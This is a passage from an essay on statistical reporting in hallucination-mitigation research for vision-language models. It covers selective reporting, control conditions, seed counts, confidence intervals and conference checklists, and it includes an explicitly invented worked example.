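Choosing which result to emphasise can also inflate a gain. The abstract of *Beyond Seeing* leads with the best Object HalBench result from four trained versions, a drop in CHAIR-S from 53.0 to 36.0. The four versions average 38.0, so the average drop is 15 points instead of 17. The full table includes all four.

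*Beyond Seeing* is otherwise unusually open about its weak results. It reports its losses in POPE F1 and AMBER coverage, as well as an incomplete POPE run. Its supplement states that its summaries of the score changes "do not establish statistical significance". These disclosures let readers see results that a more selective paper would have left out, but they don't make the estimates more precise.

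The original VCD paper, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations* (2024), also contains evidence against cherry-picking. In its supplement, a plausibility threshold of 0.5 gave the best score on MME's perception tasks. Leng and colleagues kept 0.1 as the default, so they didn't tune the threshold to that test.

Jeong and colleagues took the strongest precautions. They tuned their method on 500 images from COCO's training set, trying 18 configurations for each model (five penalty strengths at each of three layers, then one intermediate strength per layer). They then kept the chosen configuration fixed across all benchmarks and measured CHAIR on 500 images from the validation set. Luck will usually inflate the best configuration's score on the tuning images, but not its score on new ones.

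Jeong and colleagues' other tests also suggest that they didn't pick the final version by its test score. Removing one safeguard from the method would have improved CHAIR-S on the test images from 44.8 to 44.4 and the AMBER Score from 85.9 to 86.6, but they kept it. Their 7.8-point drop in CHAIR-S doesn't come from tuning on the test images, though researchers who use separate images for tuning can still choose which models and benchmarks to report.

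## Reporting rules for comparing methods

Jeong and colleagues tuned on separate images, which rules out one kind of false gain. To rule out the others, researchers need to make decisions before the run, use controls during it and add columns to the report.

### Before the run

Researchers should first write down the models, benchmarks and splits they will use, the one score that will decide the question, and the number of comparisons they plan to make. A dated public file is enough to stop them from switching to POPE's random split after seeing that the adversarial score got worse. In *metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who finds this kind of preregistration valuable but wouldn't make it compulsory.

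Researchers should also decide in advance the smallest gain they would care about. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) proposes accepting a difference between two conditions only if its paired interval excludes zero and the lower end exceeds a practical threshold chosen in advance. On a very large benchmark, this rules out gains that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

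The next step is to check whether the benchmark can detect a gain of that size. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail silently, made this calculation for its control experiments. With 50 to 114 pairs of results in each experiment, the smallest differences they could reliably detect were about 17 to 23 points, so the paper doesn't treat their null results as evidence of no effect. The same caution applies to a hallucination paper that finds "no significant loss of coverage" on a few hundred captions. To show that any loss of coverage is acceptably small, researchers need an equivalence test. They state the largest loss they would accept, say one point, and check that the interval for the change excludes losses that large or larger. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) develops such tests for repeated training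 runs and tries them on 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed.

Finally, methods should be tuned on images that don't appear in the test. Rival methods should get as many tuning attempts as the new one, or the new method's gain may only reflect a badly tuned rival.

### During the run

Researchers should rerun every baseline on the same images, with the same prompt, token limit and scoring code, so that gains don't come from differences in set-up. Every comparison should include the unmodified model with greedy decoding, even if the new method samples, because a method can gain several points on POPE just by making sampling less random.

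Each comparison also needs a control that has nothing to do with hallucination, to show how much a trivial change can achieve:

- On yes-or-no questions, add the same number to the log-odds of "yes" every time, and choose that number on the tuning images.
- On captions, lower the unmodified model's token limit until its captions are as short as the new method's.
- For a contrastive method that samples, apply the plausibility constraint alone.
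- For a method that changes selected attention heads, make the same change to random heads.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends a more general version for factual questions, in which researchers plot how much usefulness a model gives up to reach each error rate. A method that only makes the model refuse more often moves it along this curve, and the paper argues that many claimed reductions in hallucination only do this. A real improvement lowers the error rate at the same usefulness.

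If training or decoding is random, the baseline needs several seeds too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos treat reseeding as the control condition, because it gives "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". The spread of results has to come from independent runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, warns against estimating it from checkpoints of a single run.

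### What to report

| Report | False gain it helps to expose |
|---|---|
| Paired difference with a 95% interval clustered by image | A lucky draw of test images |
| The result for every seed and prompt wording | A lucky seed or wording |
| Yes rate and number of false "yes" answers, beside POPE accuracy | A shift towards "yes" |
| Coverage and caption length, beside CHAIR | Captions that mention less |
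| Scores with original and corrected labels | Agreement with wrong labels |
| Judge model, version and prompt, with human labels for some of each method's answers | A judge that treats the two methods' answers differently |
| Answers fixed and answers newly wrong | A small net gain from many changes in both directions |
| Every answer to every item | Errors in any of the figures above |

Yin and colleagues ask future studies to report how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones. The file of individual answers also lets other researchers rescore old results when someone publishes better labels.

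### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A paper presents a decoding method, M, for a 7B vision-language model and claims a two-point gain on POPE's popular split, which has 3,000 questions about 500 images. It reports its results in the usual way:

| Score | Baseline | M |
|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| CHAIR-S (lower is better) | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (lower is better) | 50.0 | 47.9 |

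M wins on every line. But the researchers copied the POPE baseline from an earlier paper that sampled its answers, while M decodes greedily.

Under the protocol, the researchers name POPE accuracy under greedy decoding as the main score and one point as the smallest gain of interest before rerunning everything. The control column uses a constant shift towards "yes" for POPE and a lower token limit for captions. All rows except the second use greedy decoding.

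| Line | Unmodified | Control | M | M minus unmodified (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE accuracy | 85.2 | 86.2 | 86.0 | +0.8 (−0.2 to +1.8) |
| POPE accuracy, sampling, mean of five seeds | 84.1 | – | 85.3 | +1.2 (+0.2 to +2.2) |
| Yes rate | 42.8 | 47.4 | 48.0 | +5.2 (+4.2 to +6.2) |
| False "yes" answers (of 1,500) | 114 | 168 | 180 | +66 (+46 to +86) |
| Answers fixed / newly wrong | – | 84 / 54 | 112 / 88 | – |
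| POPE accuracy, corrected labels | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.5 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +0.9) |
| CHAIR-S | 48.0 | 41.6 | 43.0 | −5.0 (−9.2 to −0.8) |
| Coverage | 80.0 | 76.8 | 76.5 | −3.5 (−4.6 to −2.4) |
| Words per caption | 98 | 84 | 84 | −14 (−17 to −11) |
| MMHal-Bench rate, judge model | 50.0 | – | 47.9 | −2.1 (−10.2 to +6.1) |
| MMHal-Bench rate, human labels | 46.9 | – | 46.9 | 0.0 (−8.2 to +8.2) |

*POPE accuracy.* With greedy decoding alone, the unmodified model scores 85.2%, so 1.2 of the claimed two points came from the copied baseline. The interval for the other 0.8 points includes both zero and one point, so M could still have a worthwhile gain. The control, a constant shift, scores 0.2 points higher than M. The paired interval for M's lead over it runs from −1.1 to +0.7 points, so M probably doesn't beat a constant shift by as much as one point.

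With sampling, M's gain is larger and statistically significant. But M then scores 85.3%, almost exactly what the unmodified model scores with greedy decoding.

*Yes rate and false "yes" answers.* M answers "yes" to 156 more questions, 90 about objects that POPE lists as present and 66 about objects that POPE lists as absent. Accuracy went up, but hallucination, measured by false "yes" answers, rose by more than half.

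*Answers fixed and newly wrong.* The net gain of 24 answers comes from 200 changes, 88 of them for the worse.

*Corrected labels.* The estimated gain disappears, which suggests that some of it came from saying "yes" about objects that POPE wrongly lists as present.

M lowers CHAIR-S by a statistically significant amount, but its captions are shorter and mention fewer of the objects in the image. Cutting the unmodified model's captions to the same average length lowers CHAIR-S more than M does, and the cut captions still mention slightly more of the objects than M's.

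On MMHal-Bench, the two-point gain measured by the judge is a difference of two answers out of 96. With so few questions, people can label all 192 answers from the two methods, and they find 45 hallucinations from each.

A fair abstract would report that M makes the model say "yes" more often and write shorter captions, and that simpler changes do both at least as well.

### The cost of more seeds

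M needed no training, so it was easy to repeat. For trained methods, published advice on the number of seeds varies widely. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for student researchers, recommends at least 10 seeds per configuration, and at least 30 if the effect is small. *What Broke & Why* calculates that a five-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a two-point gain about 100, and reports that most of its own team's two-point gains had been based on fewer.

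These last figures imply a standard deviation between seeds of about five points, if the calculation assumes the usual 80% power. Far fewer seeds are enough where training varies less, so a few pilot runs on the actual benchmark are a better guide to how many seeds are needed than a fixed number.

The compute needed for many training runs is a serious objection to requiring them. A hundred training runs of Lu and colleagues' method would take about 7,000 GPU-hours. Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a preregistered study of memory in agents that act in a grid world, used the same 30 seeds for every design and compared the designs seed by seed. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if a seed that gives one design a higher score tends to do the same for the other.

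A team that can do only one training run can limit its claim to the model it trained. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes comparisons of trained models from comparisons of the algorithms that trained them.

### Significance tests, intervals or neither

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a protocol for small gains that combines a paired bootstrap interval with a permutation test. The test checks how often randomly swapping the two methods' results would produce a gain at least as large as the observed one. The paper presents the protocol as a way to calibrate claims, not as a bar to publication, and warns that stricter evaluation could make modest but useful changes harder to publish. Intervals are better for calibrating claims than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant" because they show which gains remain plausible.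 For example, the p-value of about 0.12 for M's accuracy gain doesn't by itself show that a one-point gain is still plausible and a three-point gain is not.

Recht rejects significance tests and error bars, arguing that machine learning advanced without them, that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors, and that conferences should instead require open code, data and models. The history of contrastive decoding supports part of this argument. VCD's gain on POPE's random split was probably statistically significant, but control experiments were needed to show what caused it. However, rerunning open code on the same 500 images repeats any luck in which images were chosen, so readers still need an interval to judge whether a 0.3-point lead would hold on other images.

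### How to display uncertainty

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses under each score. Arawjo, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that charts should show 95% intervals. A bar extending one standard error either side of the score contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers assume it almost always does. Miller and Arawjo disagree mostly about charts, since Arawjo also wants papers to report standard errors and Miller's suggested table for comparing models includes 95% intervals.

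Either kind of bar can mislead when it belongs to a single score. Arawjo notes that two 95% bars that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, so readers who wait for a gap between them are applying a stricter test than the usual 0.05 threshold. The problem is worse when the scores are paired. In the invented example, the separate 95% intervals for M and the unmodified model are each about ±1.3 points and overlap heavily. They would overlap just as much if M had fixed 24 answers and broken none, which would be very strong evidence of a gain. *error bars*, a University of Edinburgh teaching note, also explains that we can be sure which of two models is better without knowing precisely how good either is. The most useful chart for a mitigation method therefore shows the paired difference and its interval.

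Arawjo also proposes a gradient plot, in which the bar is solid across the 95% interval and fades towards the ends of the 99.9% interval. The fading discourages readers from treating the edge of the interval as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values.

### Classical or Bayesian

A classical analysis is based on how often a procedure would mislead researchers if they used it repeatedly. A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of what seemed plausible beforehand, to give a probability for the gain itself. Miller's formulas are classical, but Williams recommends the Bayesian approach because of well-known problems with significance testing.

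Choosing between a p-value and a Bayesian probability can make little difference, as M's accuracy gain shows. The gain has a two-sided p-value of 0.12, which puts 6% in each tail. With a flat prior, which treats all gains as equally plausible in advance, the probability that the true gain is above zero is therefore 94%. That sounds more encouraging than a p-value of 0.12, but it is the same evidence.

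The choice of prior matters more than the label. Suppose a researcher expects most decoding methods to have very little effect, and so uses a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The probability that the true gain is above zero falls to 86%, and the best estimate of the gain shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.4. This is a reasonable correction for a field that mostly publishes its successes, but another researcher could choose a different prior. Publishing the individual answers lets readers redo the analysis with their own.

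### What conferences and toolkits require in 2026

NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. In the checklist, authors state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments that support its main claims. They should also state what variation the bars capture and how they calculated them. Bars of one standard error are acceptable if the paper labels them.

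The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the cost of computing, and this is generally not grounds for rejection. The conference doesn't require code unless it is central to the contribution. Another question is whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones, which partly addresses selective reporting. But M's original paper could have justified a "yes" to the error-bar question by adding the spread over five seeds to its first table, without reporting a greedy baseline, a yes rate or a coverage score.

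Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how the statistical guidance grew from a single line in 2021 to a long paragraph in 2024, and considers most of it bureaucracy.

NeurIPS provides for reanalyses more clearly in its reviewing guidelines and paper categories than in its checklist. The *NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* include a category for replications and audits, and tell reviewers that negative results are valuable when the evidence is rigorous. The main track also has a "Negative Results" category.

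Evaluation toolkits make the basic calculations easy. According to Miller, Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, has a built-in standard error calculation, and OpenAI's Evals framework uses the bootstrap. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, is designed for small test sets, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) covers its use with judge models. An automatic error bar doesn't account for variation in anything the researchers held fixed. For example, Bhat and colleagues used an extended version of the toolkit VLMEvalKit and state that their intervals cover only the choice of test items, not changes to the prompt or decoding settings.

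Compliance appears to be poor. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. He also found that AI companies that plot error bars mostly use standard errors, often without labelling them. Williams reviewed five papers for a leading conference and found one satisfactory comparison of models, though five papers are too few to generalize from. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR conference, describes adoption of the available tools as uneven. None of this evidence is specific to hallucination papers.

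Checklists also rely on what authors report about their own work. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an AI assistant tested at NeurIPS 2024 could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars, but not whether the bars came from real runs. If authors published the model's answer to every benchmark item, readers could recompute the sampling error, but they would still have to trust that the answers were genuine.
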